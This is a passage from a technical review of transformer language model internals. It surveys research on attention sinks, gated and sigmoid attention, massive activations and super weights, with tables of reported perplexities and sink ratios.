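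In an experiment that comes close to this, Kovaleva's group deleted BERT's two outliers either before or after fine-tuning it on a task. Deleting them afterwards lowered nine scores by an average of 22 points, while deleting them beforehand lowered them by about 1.5. Both deletions removed the same 48 parameters, but deleting them before fine-tuning gave the rest of the network a chance to adjust. This doesn't prove that pre-training could do without the outliers, because even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks reasonably well. The experiments by He and colleagues are better evidence of that.

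Their evidence is weaker for the last layer, where the frequent-word outliers are. They observed that the vectors entering the unembedding matrix tend to have similar kurtosis in both block designs, and suspect that the task is partly responsible. The model with an average kurtosis of 1.2 is the most likely to have no outliers, because with an average so close to the minimum, no layer is likely to have a kurtosis high enough to indicate them. It may still give common words higher scores by spreading the bonus over many coordinates. Someone could check by averaging its last-layer vectors over many texts, multiplying the average by the unembedding matrix, and seeing whether the scores rise with word frequency.

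Spreading a signal across coordinates can also fix a model after training. *QuaRot* (2024) describes a method that rotates a trained model's activations and adjusts its weights to match, so the output stays the same but the extreme values are no longer concentrated in a few coordinates. After quantisation to 4 bits, the rotated model keeps 99% of its accuracy on tasks for which it has seen no examples. So if the outliers serve a function, the model can perform it without confining them to single coordinates.

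## Attention sinks: attention spent on an uninformative token

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. It is usually the first token, which in many models is the empty BOS marker. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. They call the share of such heads the sink metric, or sink ratio. On texts of 64 tokens, the ratio was 99% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Llama 2 7B.

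### What happens when the first tokens go missing

The name comes from an attempt to save memory. While a language model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text, and the obvious way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 when the store held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

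The model needed some token that it had processed in first position, not the information in those four tokens. Perplexity stayed low, at 5.60, when the researchers replaced them with line breaks. It also stayed low when the software recomputed all keys and values from the recent tokens alone, as if the text began there. Xiao's group used this finding to build StreamingLLM, a method that always keeps the first few tokens. It ran stably on texts of four million tokens.

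How badly a model suffered varied a great deal:

| Model | Perplexity, no first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2-7B needed several first tokens to be kept, probably because its training texts did not all begin with the same one. Xiao's group trained small models to test this. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a perplexity of 18.49 with one first token kept and 18.05 with four. A model trained with the same learned token at the start of every text needed only that token, and had a perplexity of 18.01.

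### How a sink lets a head write almost nothing

Softmax makes a head attend to something even when no token is relevant, but a sink can make this almost harmless. Suppose a head has 1,000 tokens to attend to, and the sink's score is 10 above the others, which are all equal. The sink's weight is then

$$p_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 0.96$$

The other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about 4% of the average of the other tokens' values, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-operation, or no-op.

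The example also explains the collapse in streaming. Without the sink, the other weights still have to sum to one, so each becomes about 23 times larger. Heads that were adding almost nothing now add a full-strength average of irrelevant tokens. The damage shows that the model depends on the sink, but as with many ablations, the deletion causes that damage by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training.

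The details of real sinks fit the account. In Llama 3 8B, Gu's group found that the first token has much smaller value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are small too, but they point in nearly the same direction as most queries, so the scores are still high. These keys are also unusually stable. The first token can attend only to itself, so nothing later in the text affects its vectors, and if it is always BOS, its key is the same for every text. The key then works like a bias, a constant that each head can use as a threshold for other tokens to beat. (Extreme values in the first token's residual stream help to set its key apart, though a later experiment at seven billion parameters separated the two.)

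Gu's group tested whether the small value vector matters. They trained models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra slot with a learned key and a value vector fixed in advance. When the value vector was zero, 73% of heads used the slot as a sink and none used the first token. When its length was 20, only 1.5% of heads used the slot, while 26% used the first token. The loss hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence for the no-op account, because the experiment changed only the length of the value vector, the one property that should matter if the account is correct.

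*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) explains how training could produce both high attention and small value vectors. If the first token's value vector is small, attending to it does little harm, so training shifts attention there in heads that have no useful output to add. The more attention the token gets, the more its value vector disturbs those heads' outputs, so training shrinks the vector further. In copies of OLMo-7B saved during training, attention to the sink tokens in one late layer quickly rose above 90%, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

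### Whether sinks respond to the right cue

If a sink switches a head off, the head should attend to the sink when its function isn't needed and attend elsewhere when it is. Two heads behave this way. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to BOS otherwise. In the example they examined, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest.

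The other head is in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. Guo's group found that it attends to a variety of tokens in computer code from GitHub but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia prose. When they zeroed its output, the loss on code rose significantly, while the loss on prose barely changed. The head therefore mattered mainly on the text where it attended to varied tokens, which the attention map alone could not have shown.

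Both heads are chosen examples, and Guo's group say they picked theirs because its behaviour was easy to interpret. Many other heads also switch between kinds of text, but with less obvious triggers. The evidence across whole models is less clear. Gu's group found that the sink ratio hardly differed between 17 kinds of text. It fell on random tokens, from 97% to 75% in Mistral-7B and from 92% to 90% in Llama 2 7B, although one might expect most heads to have nothing useful to fetch there. This doesn't refute the account, because random text may set off some heads by accident, but it shows that the ratio is a poor measure of how many heads are idle. A head can also exceed the 30% threshold while giving most of its attention to other tokens.

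The cue is easier to control in a simpler network. Guo's group trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters in which the next character usually depended only on the current one. But after any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. Only this copying required the attention head. The head learned to attend to the previous character at a trigger and to the first token everywhere else.

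### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero's group argue that sinks also protect the network as a whole by limiting how much attention layers mix information between tokens. Repeated mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. Suppose every layer moves each token's vector 10% of the way towards the average of all tokens. The differences between tokens shrink to 3% of their original size after 32 layers, and to about two millionths after 126. If each layer moves the vectors only 1% of the way, 28% of the difference remains after 126 layers. This example exaggerates the danger, because real networks have other parts that can push vectors apart again.

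To make the argument precise, Barbero's group ask how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers. Information can travel from $i$ to $j$ by many paths, moving to another token or staying put at each layer. They prove an upper limit on the effect:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}$$

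Here $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of all heads' attention weights for one step of the path, plus an extra term when the path stays at the same token. A sink takes weight from the steps between ordinary tokens, which lowers the overall limit. More layers, more heads and longer texts raise it. If sinks are a defence against over-mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them.

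The researchers tested the prediction about length by training models of about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, varying only the maximum text length. The models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common with length before levelling off. Biologists would call this a good cue test, since the proposed danger varied while the amount of training stayed the same. But a longer text also gives a head more irrelevant tokens to ignore, so the no-op account predicts the same result even if over-mixing is not a problem. All the models also reached similar losses, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a long-text model without sinks.

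The evidence on depth comes from three released models. For these, Barbero's group used a stricter threshold and counted only heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78% |

The trend matches the prediction, but the larger models have more heads per layer as well as more layers. A model with 16,128 heads can have many that respond only to rare patterns and are otherwise idle. The trend also may not be general. Gu's group compared sizes within five model families and found clearly more sinks in larger models only in the Pythia family.

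Barbero's group also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread. Without BOS, the change affected other tokens' vectors much more. This comparison has the same weakness as deleting tokens from memory, because Gemma normally sees BOS. In the group's own small models, removing a BOS token that had always been present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). A model this impaired may spread changes widely for reasons unrelated to over-mixing. Models trained without a fixed BOS formed sinks on whichever token came first and reached nearly the same loss, 2.70.

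The no-op and over-mixing accounts are compatible, since a head that writes nothing also does no mixing. The no-op account has better support because it describes what individual heads do, and researchers have experimentally changed the small value vector it depends on. The evidence that whole networks would suffer from over-mixing without sinks is still mostly trends that have other explanations.

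Even if some attention sinks are useful, training settings can produce more of them than the model benefits from. Gu's group found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink ratio from 18% to 41%, while the loss worsened slightly, from 3.73 to 3.80.

### A proof that one task requires a sink

A mathematical proof can establish that a structure is necessary for a given design and task, which a retraining experiment can't do. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives such a proof for a task modelled on the apostrophe head and the code head.

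Each text in the task starts with BOS and contains exactly one trigger token. Every other token carries a label marking it as ordinary, and all tokens except BOS carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves three results:

- **One softmax layer.** For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error $\eta$ such that every model whose worst-case error is at most $\eta$ gives BOS at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the attention at every non-trigger position, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.
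- **Several softmax layers.** If the worst-case error is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ some layer gives BOS at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the attention at some non-trigger position after BOS.
- **One ReLU layer.** If the weights come from ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, a model can solve the task perfectly while giving BOS no attention at non-trigger positions.

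The proof for one layer works by contradiction. Suppose an accurate model sometimes gives a substantial share of attention, $\gamma$, to an ordinary token $z$ at a position where it should output zero. Ran-Milo shortens the text until little else could cancel $z$'s contribution. Shortening can't lower the weight on $z$, because softmax has fewer tokens to divide the attention among. The output is still nearly zero, so $z$'s value vector must be tiny, on the order of $\eta/\gamma$.

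But at the trigger the model has to output $z$'s content. Suppose two short texts each consist of BOS, an ordinary token and the same trigger. The ordinary token is $z$ in one text and $z'$ in the other, where $z$ and $z'$ differ in one content coordinate and both have tiny value vectors. The correct outputs differ by $(z - z')/2$. In the model, $z$, $z'$ and BOS contribute almost nothing. The trigger's own value vector can contribute more, but only along one fixed direction. Ran-Milo chooses $z$ and $z'$ so that the difference between the correct outputs doesn't lie entirely along that direction, and the model can't reproduce it. An accurate model must therefore keep its attention off ordinary tokens when it should output zero, which leaves only BOS to attend to.

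This result is strong, but the theorems cover only stacks of attention layers with one head each and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They also require the error to be below some threshold on every possible input, and they prove that such a threshold exists without giving its value. In a real language model, a head's output doesn't have to be exactly zero when the head has nothing useful to add, and later parts of the model could cancel some of it.

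Ran-Milo's experiments go a little further than the theorems. On texts of 16 tokens, softmax models with several layers, several heads and residual connections also formed sinks, while the ReLU models formed none. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had no sink, which the theorem for several layers allows.

Ran-Milo concludes that penalising attention to BOS while keeping softmax may not help, because the model may build an equivalent sink somewhere else. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) offers some support for this. It traces GPT-2's sink to three interacting components, including a bias that GPT-2 adds to its queries. Disrupting any one of them weakened the sink, removed it or moved it to another position. Many other models have sinks but lack some of these components, so they must form their sinks differently. This is some evidence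 that sinks have a function, although these models share softmax attention and much of their training data.

### Giving heads another way to switch off

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no direct way to output nothing, sinks should disappear in a design that does. Gu's group trained models with sigmoid attention, which gives each token an independent weight between 0 and 1. They trained some with normalisation, which makes the weights sum to one, and some without it. To measure sinks in the models without normalisation, they had to compute an equivalent share of attention for each token.

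| Attention | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalised | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax, one billion parameters | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid, not normalised, one billion parameters | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The comparison between the two sigmoid models is the most informative because they differ only in whether the attention weights must sum to one. Sinks appeared in the model with that requirement but not in the one without it. Language models in general therefore don't need sinks, at least up to a billion parameters, though the larger sigmoid model did slightly worse than its softmax counterpart.

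Another solution keeps softmax and adds a gate to the head's output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute the gate from the current token's vector $x$ and multiply it with the head's output $y$, coordinate by coordinate:

$$y' = y \odot \text{sigmoid}(W x)$$

When the gate is near zero, the head writes nothing, wherever its attention goes. They trained more than 30 variants, mostly of a model with 15 billion parameters, and the variants show which features of the gate matter:

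| Gate | Attention to the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current token | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| Depends on the attended tokens instead | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

Sinks nearly vanish only when each head has its own gate, and that gate responds to the current token and can close. A gate that is always at least half open leaves the sink almost untouched. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found much the same at seven billion parameters. Per-head or per-channel gates that depended on the current representation removed sinks, but gates that were constant or depended only on the token's identity or position did not. The no-op account predicts these results, which would be hard to explain if sinks were merely a side effect of an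 unrelated part of the design.

The gated model also predicted text better, but losing its sinks can't be the whole reason, because the gate that never closes gave almost half the improvement with the sink still in place. Qiu's group attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between two matrix multiplications. Extra parameters may also help a little, since adding the same number through more heads lowered perplexity to 5.95.

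In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) did not see gating reduce sinks in models with about one million parameters. Qiu's group used models thousands of times larger, so the result mainly suggests that gating's effect depends on scale. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin also removed almost all of the sink by changing the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed, and they conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. That conclusion seems too strong, because Gu's group kept the objective fixed and removed sinks by changing the normalisation. It is more likely that a sink needs both a task that leaves some heads idle and a design in which idle heads must attend to something.

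### Gates and learned sinks in released models

Gated attention has spread quickly. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use full attention, and these have a sigmoid gate. The model card of *Kimi K3*, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model, lists 24 layers of gated attention. The other 69 layers use a form of linear attention, which doesn't use softmax. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, one of which has a gate that can amplify a head's output as well as reduce it. Developers may have adopted gates for their effect on performance and stability, so the popularity of gates is weak evidence that sinks were harmful. Rizwan's group point out that the Kimi K3 report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

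Other developers keep the sink but move it out of the text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number $b$ for each head, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. With 1,000 tokens that all score 0 and $b = 10$, they sum to about 0.04. The extra term acts as a token with a fixed score and a value of zero, so a head can attend to nothing.

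This should matter most in layers where each token can attend only to its recent neighbours, because the first token is soon out of reach, as it was when Xiao's group dropped it from memory. In half of gpt-oss's layers, each token can attend to only 128 tokens. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses the same learned term and also relies heavily on short windows. It reports that the term greatly improved such models and that, with it, they matched or beat models with full attention in every layer.

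The learned term doesn't always replace the original sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested it and found that the first token still received substantial attention in several heads. Perplexity didn't improve consistently, so the design leaves the term out. An older variant fixes $b$ at zero. Xiao's group trained a small model with it, and perplexity was 19.90 when the first token was kept and 18.01 when the first four were, so the model still relied on its first tokens.

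One possible reason is that $b$ is the same for every input, while the score of a real sink depends on the query. Another is that real sinks do more than absorb attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) observes that the learned term in gpt-oss has no value vector, so it cannot add anything to a head's output. The paper proposes that the 20-billion-parameter version still uses extreme values at BOS to add a constant. If so, "no-op" is only an approximate description of some sinks. Training gpt-oss-style models with and without a learned value for the extra term would help decide between these explanations.

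### What sinks cost

Each attention head has its own total of one to distribute for each token, so a head with no useful information to retrieve loses nothing by giving its attention to the sink. Rizwan's group describes a model that gives 47% of its attention to the first token as having lost almost half of its capacity to read the text, but that would follow only if the whole model drew on one fixed stock of attention. Qiu's group found almost no difference between an ordinary model and a gated one within the lengths they had trained on. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, the ordinary model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8 at 32,000 tokens.

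The two models differed greatly when Qiu's group extended both to 128,000 tokens by changing how they encode position, without further training. The ordinary model then scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. Qiu's group suggest that the sink depends on attention scores that the new position encoding disturbs. They have not proved this, and the gate could make the model more robust for other reasons. If they are right, this sensitivity is a real drawback of a useful structure.

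The extreme values that accompany sinks make quantisation harder. Engineers who want to store only recent tokens must also keep the sink. Sinks complicate interpretability, since an attention map may mostly show where a head's unused attention goes. The mechanism can misfire when a text repeats one token many times, because in some models every copy gets the same vector as the first.

Models that take both images and text have sinks too. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured ten such models on questions about pictures. In most of the models with full attention in every layer, a single text token received 62% to 77% of the question's attention. In Gemma 4, which has only seven or eight full-attention layers, it received 10% to 22%. Some image patches also act as sinks. Ran-Milo cites a 2025 study by Seil Kang and colleagues that found these patches are often irrelevant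 to the question and concluded that attention to them wastes capacity. High attention to an irrelevant patch is weak evidence of waste by itself, for the same reason as in text. Better evidence would be that the model answers more questions correctly when someone redirects that attention to relevant patches.

### Pruning dormant heads

A head that gives nearly all its attention to a sink may be safe to delete, which would save computation. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes testing this directly by zeroing all the apparently inactive heads at once and checking whether the model still does well on benchmarks. It also argues that attention weights alone are a poor guide to which heads are inactive, and adds measures based on value vectors and on the size of each head's output. A head that gives 90% of its attention to a sink can still write something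 important if the other 10% goes to a token with a large value vector.

The code head in Llama 2 7B shows the main risk of deleting heads that seem dormant. Anyone who chose which heads to delete by running the model on Wikipedia text would remove this one and see almost no damage until the model had to write code. A fair test has to include the kinds of text on which a dormant head might become active.

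Gates make idle heads easier to find, because the gate's value measures how much of a head's output gets through. *GateSight* (2026) ranked the 384 gated heads of Qwen3.8-27B by their average gate and closed the lowest 48 completely. This reduced accuracy in predicting prose, code and mathematics two to four times less than closing 48 random heads did. Accuracy still fell somewhat, so these heads were useful at least occasionally. The average gate ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 across layers. Many heads therefore write very little most of the time, even in a model that doesn't need a sink.

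## Massive activations: enormous values at a few tokens

Tokens that act as attention sinks often carry massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for that layer. LLaMA2-7B had four, ranging in size from 477 to 2,622, and some in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000.

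In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". By Dettmers's definition, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier dimensions and LLaMA2-13B has 25. None of these is a coordinate with massive activations, so findings about outlier dimensions need not hold for massive activations, or vice versa.

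The values also appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they reach full size in the second of 32 layers (a layer is one attention block followed by one feed-forward block) and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that massive activations appear at full stops because a full stop carries little meaning, so the model loses little by overwriting it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Owen and colleagues also found them at words such as "polished" and "cold" in some Gemma 3 and Falcon models.

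### Constants that many models depend on

Setting massive activations to their averages is as harmless in other models as in LLaMA2-7B, but the effect of setting them to zero varies enormously. The table shows perplexities on Wikipedia text from Owen and colleagues:

| Model | Intact | Set to mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 7.26 | 18,441 |
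| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Setting massive activations to zero tends to do more damage in models where they appear and disappear abruptly. Gemma-7B is one exception. It has a different profile, with a spike in the last layer, but zeroing still raised its perplexity above 10²⁴.

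Sun, Chen and colleagues studied what the constants do in LLaMA2-7B by splitting an attention layer's output into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was almost the same vector at every position and changed little between texts, so it worked like a bias term. A head that attends to a sink in this model therefore still adds a nearly constant vector to the residual stream.

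### Single weights that ruin a model

The massive activations in some models depend on individual weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed one weight in an early feed-forward block of Llama-7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. As a control, they kept this weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it. Perplexity rose only to 6.08. This control is much better than zeroing typical weights because it rules out the weight's size as the explanation.

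They call such weights super weights, and most of the models they examined had no more than three. The one in LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533 and the one in LLaMA2-13B to coordinate 4743, and both coordinates have massive activations. In Llama-7B, zeroing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%.

To find out whether the smaller activation caused the damage, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation by hand. Average accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering about 43% of the loss. That figure may overstate the recovery, because on two of the seven tests the reported scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model whose perplexity was still 721. On the other five tests, the recovery was about 31%. Either way, most of the damage must have another cause. The super weight also affects the same coordinate at every other token, and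 the experiment did not restore those values.

Removing the super weight doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress common words. But a model that can no longer use the context would also predict common words, so the shift may be a result of general damage.

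They also tried the opposite, multiplying super weights by factors of up to 3. Some factor always improved accuracy, but only slightly, and trying many factors makes a small gain likely by chance. So the trained size is already close to the best one for the rest of the network.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, replicated the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing those weights had no measurable effect. They conclude that not every model has super weights. But size may just be a poor way to find them, since Yu and colleagues look for spikes in a block's inputs and outputs.

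Weights that a model depends on heavily are also poor choices for fine-tuning. When Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a science quiz fell from 61% to 26%, which is close to guessing. Fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of block raised it to 64%. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, or "experts". *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts play a similarly pivotal role.

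### From an early feed-forward block to an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the process from start to finish, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. Their feed-forward blocks use a design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two versions of its input together:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a token's normalised vector, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. For tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate is then a sum of products of two linear functions of $x$, which makes it quadratic. In the coordinates that spike, a single direction $s$ dominates this quadratic function:

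$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $s$, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. Suppose $d$ is 4,096 and $\lambda_k$ is 0.5. A vector whose cosine with $s$ is 0.9 gives an output of about 1,660, one with a cosine of 0.1 gives 20, and one pointing in a typical random direction gives about 0.5. Few tokens line up with $s$, so few spike. The spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which is why they spike together and in fixed proportions. The large $\lambda_k$ comes partly from a few unusually large entries in $W_{\text{down}}$, as one would expect from the work on super weights.

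The first token lines up with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards $s$. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary spiked when placed first, so the token's identity hardly matters. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so they line up with $s$ in much the same way. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) had already reported that first tokens and later tokens reach their extreme values in different ways.

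Once the block has written the values into the residual stream, they stay there, because later blocks add amounts that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Normalisation then shrinks the rest of the token's vector to almost nothing. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations at the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, so the vector's length is about 2,968. Normalisation divides the vector by this length and multiplies it by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, which turns the massive activations into about 55 and −32.5, and an ordinary value of 0.5 into about 0.01. The next block therefore receives nearly the same vector for every token with massive activations.

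A head computes its keys from this normalised vector, so these tokens get nearly the same key in every text. In some heads, most queries lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens, so those heads have an attention sink. Near the end of the model, another feed-forward block cancels the massive activations by writing values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks creates them and the sixty-second removes them.

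This mechanism fits the proposed function well, because massive activations provide the key a sink needs, one that doesn't depend on the text. But Profet's account of menstruation also fitted well, so the proposed function still needs testing.

### Sinks without massive activations

One test is to give a model a fixed key directly. The extra term that kept massive activations out of GPT-2 did this by adding a learned key and value to every head. When Sun, Chen and colleagues instead put a learned sink token at the start of each text, massive activations still formed.

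Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the extra key and value and got less consistent results. The largest activations in GPT-2 shrank as before, but the model scored consistently lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. In a one-billion-parameter LLaMA, the largest activation did not shrink (1,512, compared with 1,416 in the standard model). The extra key attracted attention in layers 3 to 6, then attention returned to BOS. So this LLaMA still used its massive activations even though it had a learned alternative.

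Sun, Canziani and colleagues approached the problem from the other side. If normalisation turns massive activations into a sink key, changing the normalisation should affect them. They trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
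| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich norm normalises each block's output as well as its input, which limits how much a block can add to the stream. In the query-key variant, attention blocks normalise their input only for computing queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces the usual normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately into a fixed range, so one large coordinate can't shrink the others.

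All three alternatives have nearly the usual share of sinks or more, and their largest activations are 7 to 40 times smaller. Their perplexity is also slightly better. The DynamicTanh model still used the first token as its sink but must have set that token's key apart in some other way. Models with these design changes therefore don't need massive activations to form sinks or predict text well.

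Sun, Canziani and colleagues also conclude from the query-key variant that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. Another reason activations are small in that model could be that a huge one would enter the computation of the value vectors at full size, which could strongly push training away from such activations.

None of these models has the standard design, so they don't show whether a plain pre-norm model needs massive activations. The closest test comes from Owen and colleagues, who trained their LLaMA with Target Variance Rescaling, a method that rescales the weights during training without changing the architecture. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235, while average accuracy on a set of benchmarks rose from 50.3% to 52.5%. The median activation also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so 235 still counts as massive under the criterion of 1,000 times the median.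 A pre-norm model evidently doesn't need activations in the thousands, but it may still need some that are far larger than the rest.

### What else changes their size

In further runs, Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed and changed other parts of the recipe:

| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
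| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of dimension 8 instead of 32 of dimension 128 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Separate gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Separate gate for each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
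| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations can form without SwiGLU. In a model with an older feed-forward design, GeLU, the largest activation reached 3,369. In a model with only attention blocks, it reached 637, and the values built up gradually over several layers.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a larger head dimension, meaning longer query and key vectors, leaves more room to separate the sink's key from the others. Cutting the dimension to 8 also makes the attention blocks much smaller, which could itself reduce sinks. The run with 512 small heads controls for this because it has the same total size as the standard model. Its sink ratio was still only 11%.

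In trained models that keep pre-norm, gating can shrink massive activations much more than it reduces sinks. With one gate shared by all heads, the largest activation fell by more than 90%, while about two-thirds of the usual sinks remained. This is hard to explain if every sink in a pre-norm model relies on enormous values.

In the last row, where the loss ignored the first 1,023 positions, the sink ratio fell to 13% while the largest activation became ten times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as evidence that sinks mostly help with predictions from short contexts. However, they measured the sink ratio over 64 tokens in every model, and this model was not trained to make predictions at those positions. It could still have many sinks in longer contexts. Measuring its attention beyond position 1,024 would show whether it does, and whether its record activations serve any sinks.

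### Removing the values from a trained model

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In a trained LLaMA3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to BOS. The BOS vector then stayed within about twice the length of other tokens' vectors, and the share of heads with a sink, normally 85% to 100% in the middle layers, dropped to zero. Other models gave similar results, but some, such as Pythia 410M, build up their massive activations in several stages, and the effect was complete only when the researchers removed every stage.

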